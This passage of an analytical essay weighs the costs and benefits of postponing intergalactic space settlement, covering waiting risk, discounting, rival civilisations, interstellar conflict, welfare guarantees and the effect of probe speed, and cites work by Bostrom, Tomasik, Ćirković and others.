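Suppose the waiting risk, the chance of a catastrophe that permanently rules out expansion, is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent a century. Each year of waiting then reduces the expected value of expansion by one part in 10,000. This reduction is 550,000 times the yearly cosmological loss. Over a wait of t years, the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − h)^t, where h is the yearly risk.

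| Yearly loss | Multiple of the cosmological loss | Lost over 1,000 years | Lost over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 550,000 | 9.5% | practically everything |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,500 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 55 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 in 5.5 billion (receding galaxies only) | 1 | 0.00002% | 0.018% |

The third row is close to a traditional estimate for natural disasters. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković cites about 1 in 100 million a year for an asteroid impact that kills everyone, though he mentions a critic who thinks nobody has studied the human consequences well enough to give a number. A civilisation that can build intergalactic probes could presumably deflect an asteroid, but the estimate shows how little danger it takes to outweigh the loss of galaxies.

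Bostrom's trade of ten million years for one percentage point of risk shrinks drastically when waiting is itself risky. If each year of waiting loses one part in 10,000 instead of one part in a billion, raising the odds of success from 80 to 81 percent is worth a wait of about 124 years, down from 12 million. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a model by Binder in which the matching rule is to launch once the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the background risk. The first decades of preparation might well improve the prospects of a launch by more than one part in 10,000 a year, but it is hard to believe that the ten-thousandth year would.

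Waiting adds only the danger that an earlier launch would have removed. Postponing a distant colony gives up protection against a disease that would kill everyone on Earth but not reach the colony. Launching sooner would not help against a hostile AI that would destroy the colony as well.

Settlements near Earth could provide much of this protection without anyone leaving the solar system. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, sets out the usual argument. A catastrophe ends humanity only if it reaches every group of people, and a single disaster might not reach self-sufficient colonies. One objection is that some dangers, such as a misaligned superintelligence, would probably strike every settlement together. Gottlieb replies that colonies would still remove the rest of the risk. Another objection is that refuges on Earth would be cheaper. Those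 wouldn't protect against the largest asteroids, however, and he considers the cost comparison unsettled.

As a rough calculation, if each of four settlements has a 1 percent chance of destruction per century, the failures are unrelated, and survivors rebuild any lost settlement by the century's end, the chance that all four fail in the same century is 1 in 100 million. That is 1 in 10 billion a year, which is less than the cosmological loss. But a 1 in a million chance each year of a disaster that destroys all four would bring the total back to thousands of times that loss. Nearby colonies therefore help a great deal against plagues and impacts, and the remaining expected loss from waiting depends almost entirely on dangers that can cross the solar system.

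The risk of waiting might fall on its own. Bostrom cites Aschenbrenner's suggestion that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 halved every century, the total over an endless wait would be only about 1.4 percent. The most dangerous period might also come before anyone can build the probes, in which case the bargain wouldn't add that risk. But Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as new technologies arrive, unless well-aligned superintelligence helps to prevent wars and counter new weapons, so we can't assume a long wait would be safe.

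Waiting risk affects nearly every version of growth values, including those that value one great civilisation regardless of how many galaxies it fills. The safeguard would be to begin the long wait only after independent settlements exist and the measured risk is low, and to allow an early launch if the risk rises. Ćirković points out that messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, so fears about remote colonies drifting out of control hardly apply there. The growth side would also want to help run the safety measures, because its partners in the deal may expect settlement to be bad on balance, in which case they would not share its loss if expansion never happened.

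### Caring less about later centuries

Some people value a benefit less simply because it comes later. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1 / (1 + r)^t of its value. At a rate of 1 percent, a thousand-year wait removes 99.995 percent of the value. A rate of 0.001 percent removes only about 1 percent over the same wait, but that is still as much as would be lost to galaxies receding out of reach over 55 million years.

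Many people seem to discount much more steeply than that. Gottlieb cites a telephone survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney in which respondents would give up 45 lives in a hundred years' time to save one life today, which implies a discount rate of about 4 percent a year. A second study found ratios of up to 243 to 1, though Gottlieb notes that these findings are controversial. He also thinks it is almost certainly indefensible to discount people's well-being purely because of when it occurs. Cowen and Parfit object that such discounting could justify someone's death from cancer at 25 because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert.

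Discounting sometimes accounts for the chance that the future never arrives. In that case, a planner who also subtracts waiting risk counts the same danger twice.

Anyone who discounts at a constant rate high enough to mind a thousand-year wait should want settlement soon and close to home, and should care very little about other galaxies. Even light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large one. At a discount rate of 0.001 percent a year, anything that happens 2.5 million years from now counts for about one part in 70 billion of its full value.

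Making the wait safer doesn't help them, but a different deal might. They could settle the solar system early, and perhaps a few neighbouring stars, in exchange for giving up a say over distant galaxies that are worth almost nothing to them. If the deal also postponed the nearby settlements, the delay would need to be short. At a 1 percent discount rate, even ten years would reduce the value of those settlements to them by about 9 percent.

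### People who are alive now

Person-affecting views can provide another reason for impatience, separate from discounting. On these views, what matters is the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway, and creating additional happy people isn't a benefit in itself. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom considers what such views imply about delay. If practically nobody alive today will live to use the resources of space, people alive today would lose an average of about 40 years of life each from extinction, but nothing from postponing settlement.

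But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to assign less than about a 1 percent chance to technology letting some people alive today live to see settlement. Those people might gain billions of years of experience, so even a small chance could be enormously valuable to them. They would have to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the danger of dying of old age first. If a delay outlasted them, they would lose everything expansion could offer them, whether it lasted two hundred years or two hundred million.

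Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how to price delay in lifetimes. The calculation concerns when to launch superintelligence, not when to settle space, but the structure is the same. Without the launch, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

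(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately. That holds for any x below about 97 percent. Waiting can reduce x, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. With an average of 40 years left and a constant death rate, a year's wait loses about 2.5 percent of the people who could have benefited, more than 100 million times the cosmological loss. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial danger is very high and safety improves slowly.

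Discounting the future pushes the best launch date later if life after the launch would be longer but no better, because the extra centuries are far away and the danger is immediate. It can push the date earlier if life would also be much better.

None of this requires reaching other galaxies. If medicine improved during the wait and death rates fell to the level Bostrom assumes, about 93 percent of people would survive a hundred-year delay and about half would survive a thousand-year one. The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars, around a dozen for each person now alive. Bostrom grants that extra wealth adds little to a rich person's well-being today, though he suspects future technology could turn more resources into longer and richer lives. Even so, people with person-affecting views would lose far less if the bargain postponed only distant launches and left medicine and nearby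 settlement alone.

Views of this general kind may be common. In a survey that Gottlieb describes, Schubert and colleagues asked people in the United States and Britain to compare no catastrophe, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and the death of everyone. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only about a quarter thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was the bigger loss, as someone thinking mainly of the lost future would. Negotiators who speak only for Bostrom's total view might therefore find that many supporters of settlement care much more about the next century.

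### Somebody else gets there first

If other civilisations are expanding from elsewhere, they will keep taking galaxies while people here wait. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use how early humans appeared to try to estimate how near these civilisations are. Life probably has to get through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation, so the chance that a planet has produced one rises steeply with time. Because many stars will last hundreds of times longer than the Sun, more than 99 percent of advanced life should, on most assumptions, appear after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no new civilisation could find it empty.

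They estimate that such civilisations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. This is consistent with the empty sky we see if the civilisations expand at a large fraction of light speed, because they would then have already taken most of the places from which anyone could see them coming.

The cost of delay follows from when the frontiers meet. A rival that would reach Earth in a billion years meets an expansion leaving Earth today after about half a billion. Leaving a year later doesn't slow the rival, so our expansion gets half a year less before it hits the border. If rivals are equally close on all sides and the meeting is M years away, the share of volume lost is about

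3 × 0.5 / M = 1.5 / M.

This gives an annual loss of one part in 130 million if the meeting is in 200 million years, and one part in 1.3 billion if it is in 2 billion years. These losses are about 41 and 4 times Ord's figure, and they replace it because the galaxies near the edge of the reachable universe would go to rivals in any case. A million-year wait would lose between 0.075 and 0.75 percent. These estimates are somewhat too high, since M is the time until the first meeting and the other rivals will be farther away. However, in one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, with expansion at half the speed of light, there is a 1 percent chance of a meeting within 19 million years, and a million-year wait could then lose about 8 percent.

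The loss from delay is easier to calculate exactly for a single rival. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and derives a formula for the volume left to the later starter. Suppose a rival 3 billion light-years away has just become visible. Adding a year's delay to Olson's formula gives a loss of one part in 2.2 billion if both sides travel at half the speed of light, and one part in 320 million if both travel at 90 percent. Faster travel increases the loss because the rival is closer by the time we see it start. At 90 percent of the speed of light, it has already covered nine tenths of the distance.

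Nobody has seen a rival civilisation, and the estimate is unreliable because we don't know how many exist unseen. In an example from Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), a civilisation starting today ends up with an average of 0.31 cubic billion light-years, compared with 20,000 for a pulse of light with no competition. Civilisations that start very early get hundreds of times more than those starting today. But Olson chose the rate at which civilisations appear in this example because it gave convenient timescales, and considered rates across five orders of magnitude.

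Some researchers try to narrow the range by reasoning from our own existence. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and so favours a universe full of civilisations. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) applies this assumption and concludes that expanding life will fill most of the cosmos if fast travel is practical. The essay *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates that others will have settled 95 percent of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives, though its author gives a range of 30 to 95 percent in the comments. The same essay describes an analysis by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that draws no special conclusion from our existence and finds that life is probably very rare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses several of these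 approaches, but there is no agreement on which is right. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without any visible sign, in which case seeing no frontier would be weaker evidence that none exists.

The added loss is therefore zero if we are alone, and probably four to forty times the cosmological loss if Hanson and colleagues are right. Either way, a thousand-year wait loses very little. A rival would have to be very close to matter as much as a 1 in 10,000 risk from waiting.

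How much someone minds also depends on who they want living in those galaxies. Someone who wants human descendants or human values to spread loses every galaxy that a rival takes, while someone who thinks alien lives are just as good loses only the galaxies that no one else would settle. By the essay's estimate, those are 30 percent of the remaining 5 percent, or 1.5 percent of the reachable universe. *What Is At Stake?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly argues that if others will fill space anyway, our actions decide only part of the future's value, though still an astronomical amount.

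A clause allowing an immediate launch if astronomers spotted a rival would help somewhat. At 90 percent of light speed, a civilisation starting a billion light-years away would become visible about 110 million years before it arrived. That leaves plenty of time to launch, but the rival would already have taken most of the space in between. If astronomers couldn't detect the expansion, there would be no warning.

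### A wait that never ends

Ćirković's worry is more political. He is replying to Émile Torres, who argues that settlers would evolve into different species and fight endless wars. Ćirković takes the concern about suffering seriously but finds the prediction of endless war unpersuasive. He sees "a very real risk" that people will take sceptical arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. He adds that if humans give up on settlement, the second, third or 275th intelligent species to evolve will settle the Galaxy instead.

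For most growth values, preventing expansion is far worse than delaying it. A thousand-year delay loses one part in 5.5 million of the reachable galaxies. If the agreement has even a 1 percent chance of becoming a permanent ban, the expected loss from that risk is 55,000 times greater. People with person-affecting views see less difference, since a delay that outlasts them is as bad as a ban.

A postponement could become permanent partly because each extension would lose so little. Whenever the wait was due to end, someone could point out that another century would lose only one part in 55 million, and that the extra research might prevent a disaster. This argument would be about as good the hundredth time as the first. Meanwhile, the people who wanted to launch might lose interest or political support. Gottlieb expects voters to discount the distant future and pass expensive projects on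 to their children, so settlement might never happen even if no one decided to ban it.

Enforcing a delay could also cause problems. Ćirković argues that if diversity among settlers is a reason to stay home, it is also a reason to suppress diversity on Earth, which would require a repressive government. A temporary delay needn't require one, but somebody would have to be able to stop every launch, including secret ones. An organisation with that power might not want to give it up when the delay ended.

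The obvious safeguard is a time limit in the treaty, but it would help little if the growth side couldn't launch when the limit expired. This could happen if the other side controlled every launch site, or if nobody had kept up the ability to build probes.

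## The suffering-focused case for waiting

The growth side loses little from a safe wait that eventually ends, but the wait is only worth bargaining over if the suffering-focused side gains from it. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik bases his 70 percent estimate on a comparison between the suffering that settlement would cause and the suffering it would prevent. He worries about suffering in wildlife, simulations and pain-like programs, but settlers might also relieve existing suffering or prevent something worse.

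### Rescue missions and worse neighbours

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would help suffering wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that such missions would prevent more suffering than expansion would cause. Nobody has found animals elsewhere, and most alien life may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want settlers to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to use energy on rescues. Spreading life is also easier than rescuing it, since a capsule of microbes is much simpler to build than a probe that can look after a biosphere.

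Tomasik would expect total suffering to rise even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and settlers were committed to helping them, because a star's energy could run many more minds than a biosphere contains. If settlers ran a billion times as many, suffering per mind would have to fall a billionfold to keep the total from rising. This is his best argument because it doesn't require settlers to be cruel.

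Settlers from Earth might also prevent suffering by reaching galaxies before a less humane civilisation does. In Tomasik's example, humane settlers would cause half a unit of suffering and aliens would cause one. If humane people were sure to stay in control, settlement would be better whenever the chance of aliens coming later was above 50 percent. But a rogue AI or ruthless competition might displace humane values. Suppose that has a 50 percent chance of happening and would be as bad as alien settlement. The expected suffering from settlement is then

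0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units,

and the chance of aliens has to exceed 75 percent before settlement is the lesser harm.

Tomasik found it hard to be that confident about aliens. In Hanson and colleagues' later model, however, expanding civilisations eventually fill the universe, which would put the chance close to 100 percent and make settlement from Earth the better option on Tomasik's own numbers. He says calculations like this are a main reason he remains unsure. He also thinks the comparison could go the other way, because people tend to build minds like their own, and those may be more capable of suffering than the minds aliens would build. The 70 percent is a personal judgement about all of this rather than the result of a model.

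### Whether settlers would fight

Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in a 2018 *Futures* article that space settlement would lead to catastrophic wars, and summarised the argument in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Settlers on different worlds would grow apart, partly through natural selection but mostly by modifying their own bodies and brains. They would struggle to understand each other's motives, and might even doubt that the others were conscious. A settlement that couldn't trust its neighbour would build defences, the neighbour would take these for preparations to attack, and both would arm further.

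On Earth, a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan, can break this cycle. Torres thinks distance rules this out in space, since even a message to the planet Gliese 581 d, which is nearby by galactic standards, takes 20 years. Deterrence would fail too, because a victim might not know which of billions of species to retaliate against, and a frightened neighbour would have reason to strike first.

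Torres concludes that every second of delay is "immensely desirable", in a passage that the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Danaher explains that Torres relies on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who follows that rule should refuse to launch as long as a catastrophic war remains possible, however unlikely it becomes.

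In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković replies that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, so beings who copy and redesign themselves would probably give them up. He also argues that interstellar war makes little sense. Invaders would take many years to arrive, and the defenders would have a huge advantage and could destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. A weapon that scattered the stars of the Milky Way would have to release more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would produce, and would take tens of millions of years or more to work. Ćirković accepts that fanatics might fight anyway, but expects them to find it easier to spread their ideas by radio.

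Danaher is also sceptical, because he thinks isolated settlements that share no resources would have less to fight over than people crowded together on Earth. He reads Torres as showing, at most, that nobody could rule out a war, which is a much weaker claim than that war is likely.

Torres has a stronger argument about government. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites Kohler's estimate, based on past empires, that a government can't hold together if a one-way message takes more than about three months. Even at light speed, a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take over four years. Ćirković accepts that message delays of thousands or millions of years would have at least some of the consequences Torres describes.

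Ćirković gives good reasons to think that interstellar war would be rare. His prediction about peaceful motives is less convincing, because it concerns unknown beings, and Tomasik expects competition to shape them too. But most of Ćirković's reply is about violence between settlements. The same defensive advantage would make it hard for outsiders to stop a settlement from torturing its own simulated minds.

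Torres also raises this danger, arguing that among so many future beings, someone would run such simulations. Ćirković objects that this leaves out the good simulations, which he says would compensate for the bad ones even on the most suffering-averse theories. That is wrong, because on some of those theories no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering. If nobody can police distant settlements, the safeguards for the minds in them must be in place before launch. That is a reason to wait for particular safeguards, whereas Torres advises waiting as long as possible.

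### The case that a settled future would be good

Some people who have considered these dangers still expect a settled future to be good. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) reach this conclusion for most, though not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge the future by the welfare in it. Their first approach, extrapolating from today's world, gives no clear answer. In their model, the future is good if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives insects and other small animals much more weight.

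Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument concerns what powerful future beings will want. Such beings might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things we consider neutral, or want the exact opposite of what we want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is by far the least likely. Many beings might deliberately create very happy minds, while few would want to create minds in agony. Most suffering would then be a side effect of other activities, and even slight concern for the minds that settlers used as tools could prevent a lot of it. Minds designed for happiness would also produce more welfare from the same resources than minds created for other purposes.

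Factory farming is an awkward example for this argument because it shows how much suffering people can cause without wanting any. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge the problem and leave open how the digital tools would fare if nobody cared about them. They also accept that someone might create minds in agony for strategic reasons. Their conclusion seems reasonable for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but it depends on unintended effects staying small relative to intended ones.

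It also doesn't contradict Tomasik's forecast, which leaves out happiness. A future with a hundred times as much happiness as suffering could still contain far more suffering than Earth does. Gottlieb describes a thought experiment by Althaus in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in utopia. People with different values will disagree about how many would have to live in the utopia before they would create that world. Someone who answers 10,000 could accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of a large, happy civilisation. Evidence that the future will be happy is irrelevant to someone who would refuse at any number. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that settlement looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views, at least if the universe would otherwise stay empty.

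### How much suffering a delay prevents

If every settled galaxy contains about the same amount of suffering, a year's delay prevents one part in 5.5 billion of the total, the same share that the growth side loses. A million-year delay prevents about 0.018 percent.

In absolute numbers, this is still enormous. By Bostrom's lower estimate, a second's delay means 30 trillion fewer lives in the Virgo Supercluster. If only one in a million of those lives would have been miserable, the delay spares 30 million people, so Torres has a point about every second. But these large numbers also multiply the benefit of making settlement safer. If N is the number of galaxies within reach today and s is the expected suffering in each, the expected total after a wait of t years is roughly

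N × e^(−t / 5.5 billion) × s × (1 − q),

where e^(−t / 5.5 billion) is the share of those galaxies still within reach and q is the share of each galaxy's suffering that people have learned to prevent. A million-year wait that brings q to just 1 percent prevents about 55 times as much suffering through learning as through lost galaxies. Without any learning, it would take nearly 4 billion years of delay to halve the suffering.

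The same formula shows how waiting could backfire. If a million-year delay raised the suffering per settled galaxy by 0.02 percent, perhaps because a regime indifferent to suffering took power in the meantime, that would cancel the benefit of settling fewer galaxies.

Rival civilisations could also cancel the reduction in suffering from waiting. A galaxy that recedes beyond our reach may stay empty, but one that aliens take will contain whatever suffering they cause. In Tomasik's example, a galaxy's expected suffering is 0.75 units if settlers from Earth take it and 1 unit if aliens do. Hanson and colleagues' meeting times imply that a million-year wait would lose between 0.075 and 0.75 percent of our eventual territory to rivals. This would increase total suffering by about 0.025 to 0.25 percent of what settlers from Earth would have caused.

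A small improvement in the settlers would more than make up for this. If waiting reduced the chance of humane values losing control from 50 to 49 percent, expected suffering would fall from 0.75 units to 0.745, or about 0.7 percent. A delay alone would have to last about 37 million years to prevent that much suffering, even if there were no rivals.

### What people would have to learn or build

The easiest improvements for both sides to accept are those that let settlers do what they want without causing suffering. Gottlieb points out that factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, and that growing meat without the animal could one day satisfy them just as well. Likewise, if researchers learned which features of a program make it suffer, engineers might be able to build one that does the same work without those features. Tomasik suggests that people might even discover suffering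 in routine physical processes and find a way to re-engineer them. He expects most people to support that if it required no big sacrifice of happiness. These improvements would not stop someone who wanted to cause suffering, or who threatened to cause it to get something else.

Settlers would also have to keep their values. A probe that protects minds on arrival is little use if its descendants abandon that goal a million years later, and Tomasik doubts that minds that keep modifying themselves can easily preserve their goals. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that this century could lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time. If so, the moral progress the suffering-focused side hopes for has to come early in the wait. Later researchers could still improve the engineering, but the people in charge might no longer care about the results.

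Waiting lets people postpone the choice until they know more, but this has option value only if those who eventually choose do better than people would today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that future decision-makers would need better values or a better understanding of what settlement would be like, and would have to be unselfish and coordinated enough to hold back when that was right.

People wise enough to use a delay well would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. Indifferent or malicious rulers would cause most of the suffering, and they are the least likely to hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled the value of the future with a 90 percent confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 units, and found that the option value of humanity surviving to make the choice was only 0.07. This doesn't directly measure the value of postponing a launch, but the same weakness applies to both.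 Waiting is most useful if future people are well-meaning but careless, since research could show them what to avoid and an agreed launch condition could make them act on it.

### What a guarantee could promise

Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) gives an argument for such a condition. It says that people should not take an action now if all of the following are true:

- The action is effectively irreversible.
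- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- People can postpone the action without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks starting irreversible settlement meets all four conditions, so people should not start unless someone has first demonstrated robust constraints on suffering. Ord's figures support the last condition for growth-minded people who are patient and can wait safely. It fails for people who hope to live to see other stars, or if waiting is dangerous.

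The argument leaves open how reliable the prevention has to be. Kovic (2021) argues that even a weakly suffering-focused view creates an obligation to make settlement as safe as possible, and to start building the governance for it beforehand. But "as safe as possible" doesn't determine when to launch, because another century of research might always make settlement a little safer, so a welfare guarantee needs a numerical threshold for reliability.

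Suppose each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster over its whole history. People would then expect

20 billion × 1 / 1 billion = 20 disasters.

If galaxies fail independently, the chance of avoiding every disaster is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million.

| Chance of disaster in each galaxy | Expected disasters | Chance of no disaster anywhere |
|---|---|---|
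| 1 in 1 million | 20,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20 | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 20 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 2 trillion | 0.01 | 99% |

Testing could not show that settlement was safe enough for the last row. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 2 trillion, engineers would need about six trillion trials without a failure. Each trial would have to reproduce the history of a settled galaxy, and a simulation detailed enough to do that might contain suffering minds. A mathematical proof that the probes follow their design wouldn't be enough either, because the designers might be wrong about which systems can suffer.

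The table assumes independent failures, but probes copied from one design could share a flaw. If a shared flaw were the only danger and had a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, the expected number of disasters would still be 20, but there would almost certainly be none, with a tiny chance of 20 billion. Someone who required 99 percent confidence that nothing goes wrong anywhere would accept this risk and reject the independent one, even though the expected harm is the same. Someone who especially fears the worst outcomes might choose the independent risk instead.

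A limit on expected suffering is much easier to meet than a ban on any disaster, if the limit is set relative to the suffering expected without a deal. Suppose that without a deal, one galaxy in a hundred would go badly, for a total of 200 million disasters. Safeguards that reduced the rate to one in a million would leave 20,000 disasters and prevent 99.99 percent of the harm. Delay alone would have to last about 50 billion years to prevent as much.

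An absolute limit would be nearly as hard to meet as a ban. If all settled galaxies together could contain no more suffering than Earth does now, each star system could have only about a two-billion-trillionth of Earth's current amount. The relative limit, however, allows a great deal of suffering. In a galaxy with a hundred billion stars and Bostrom's ten billion people around each, a single disaster could affect 10^21 people. Even at one disaster per billion galaxies, anyone whose answer to Althaus's question was more than 100 billion people should find that much suffering unacceptable.

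The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Gottlieb reserves the term "suffering catastrophe" for futures in which lives are much worse on the whole, and doesn't count an increase in suffering that comes merely from having more people. That definition would exclude a galaxy where nearly everyone flourished but a billion minds were in agony, which the suffering-focused side would presumably want to include.

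In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik doesn't think any safeguards would be good enough. Omelas is the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Tomasik considers it better than almost any future we can realistically expect, because space settlers would create astronomical numbers of minds and could never eliminate the risk that some would suffer terribly. Requiring a guarantee against any such suffering would therefore ban expansion permanently. For the delay to end, the requirement has to be a limit on expected suffering, and negotiators should set that limit before the delay begins. Otherwise, the suffering-focused side would have reason to keep waiting for even the smallest improvement.

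### Why outright opponents might accept a delay

Someone who agrees with Tomasik about Omelas might still take the deal, since Tomasik himself recommends compromise. He sees no acceptable way to stop technological progress permanently. Society would have to collapse, or a world government would have to ban the technology, and most people would consider either one a dystopia. Even a benign government would probably lose power eventually. If resistance has a 1 percent chance of preventing all the suffering, and a deal has a 50 percent chance of preventing a fifth of it, the deal prevents ten times as much on average.

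Tomasik also expects the two sides to deal with each other repeatedly, as in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each side can gain in a single round by exploiting the other but both do better if they keep cooperating. For example, they could stop funding opposing campaigns and spend the money on a project they both support. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating. Tomasik therefore thinks suffering reducers should start by cooperating and stop temporarily if the growth side makes no concessions.

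He also worries about reputation. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent suffering, but a hostile campaign could turn "suffering reducer" into a term of abuse, much as violence by a few people has damaged the animal movement. A compromise also protects his side if his forecast is wrong. He thinks there is a roughly 30 percent chance that technology would reduce suffering overall, in which case successful resistance would be a mistake.

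The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, similarly says that people who see no positive value in creating happy lives have strong practical reasons to seek compromises, especially since many value systems already agree on preventing the worst outcomes. It adds that nobody knows whether a civilisation from Earth would cause more suffering than another civilisation using the same resources.

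Delay suits outright opponents of expansion particularly well because they lose nothing they want by waiting. A million-year delay would put about three million galaxies beyond the reach of settlers from Earth. It would also give opponents time to persuade people never to launch, which is the permanent postponement that Ćirković fears. In exchange, opponents would have to promise to stop objecting once settlement meets the agreed limit. Anyone who believes that even one disaster is too many would find that promise hard to keep, so the growth side has good reason to ask which standard its partners hold before it agrees to wait.

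## Leaving later, travelling slower, or claiming first and populating later

A proposal to slow expansion could mean three things. People could launch the same probes later, launch now at a lower speed, or send fast probes now to claim distant galaxies but leave them empty until someone meets the welfare guarantee. For growth-oriented values, a safe million-year postponement loses about 0.018 percent of the reachable galaxies, a low speed limit can lose most of them, and claiming first loses almost none.

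### A small cut in speed loses a lot

For probes that keep up their speed, the number of reachable galaxies goes with the cube of that speed. Dropping from 99 to 98 percent of light speed therefore loses

1 − (98/99)³ ≈ 3 percent

of them, as much as waiting roughly 165 million years. Halving the speed loses seven-eighths. A delay would have to last more than 11 billion years to lose as many.

Probes that can't maintain their speed don't get as far. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes would get if they accelerated once, at launch, and then coasted. The last column shows the cube rule's prediction.

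| Launch speed | Farthest reach (light-years) | Galaxies reached | Share of the 99% total | Cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 3% | 13% |

(They count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion.)

A coasting probe loses momentum as space stretches, but the faster it starts, the smaller the share of its speed it loses. When space has doubled in size, a probe launched at 99 percent of light speed still travels at 96 percent, while one launched at 50 percent has slowed to 28 percent. Even the difference between 99 and 98 percent matters much more for coasting probes than for probes that maintain their speed. Repeating Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation for coasting probes at 98 percent gives a loss of about 17 percent,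 the same as from about a billion years of delay.

Probes can recover most of this loss by stopping to re-accelerate. Those launched at half the speed of light go 86 percent farther if they stop every billion years to get back up to speed (Sandberg 2018, *Space races*). That multiplies the volume they reach by more than six. The cube rule describes probes like these quite well.

Slower travel might still appeal to the growth side if it saved much energy at launch, but it doesn't. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of six hours of sunlight for the whole campaign is for travel at 80 percent of light speed. At 50 percent the launches need about half an hour of sunlight, and at 99 percent a little over two hours. Launching at 99 percent takes less energy than at 80 percent because antimatter probes are much lighter than fusion probes, even though Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 of the fast probes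 to each galaxy instead of two, in case dust destroys some on the way. With the cautious 500-ton payload, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still trivial next to 165 million years.

Dust could force everyone to travel more slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes might have difficulty getting beyond the Local Group if dangerous grains were ten times more common than they estimate.

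Halving the probes' speed would prevent seven-eighths of the suffering, provided each galaxy would contain the same amount and nobody else settled the galaxies left unreached. That is more than any delay the growth side is likely to accept would prevent. But the growth side would lose seven-eighths of what it wants, and the galaxies that probes did reach would be no safer. Slower probes would arrive later, which would give researchers at home more time to work out better instructions and radio them to the probes. Fast probes could allow the same time by waiting after they arrive, without losing any galaxies.

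### When faster probes are worth waiting for

However soon a probe leaves, a faster one may leave later and overtake it. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this problem "incessant obsolescence", and other writers call it the incentive trap. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) describes a result by Andrew Kennedy, who showed that if speeds grow exponentially, some launch date gives the earliest arrival. A probe that leaves in t years for a place L light-years away arrives after

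t + L / v(t)

years, where v(t) is the speed available at launch as a fraction of light speed. Waiting one more year brings the arrival forward as long as the yearly percentage growth in speed, multiplied by the travel time, comes to more than 100 percent.

People should therefore delay a 100-year trip to a nearby star while speeds are improving by more than 1 percent a year, and a billion-year trip to another galaxy while speeds are improving by more than one part in a billion a year. The waiting eventually ends, because speeds can't keep growing exponentially as they approach the speed of light.

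Sandberg gives a similar rule for two launches. A second fleet that leaves d years after the first arrives before it if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

Suppose one fleet leaves at 95 percent of light speed and another leaves a million years later at 99 percent. The later fleet arrives first everywhere beyond about 24 million light-years. At the average density of galaxies, the earlier fleet would arrive first at about 50 galaxies, out of billions.

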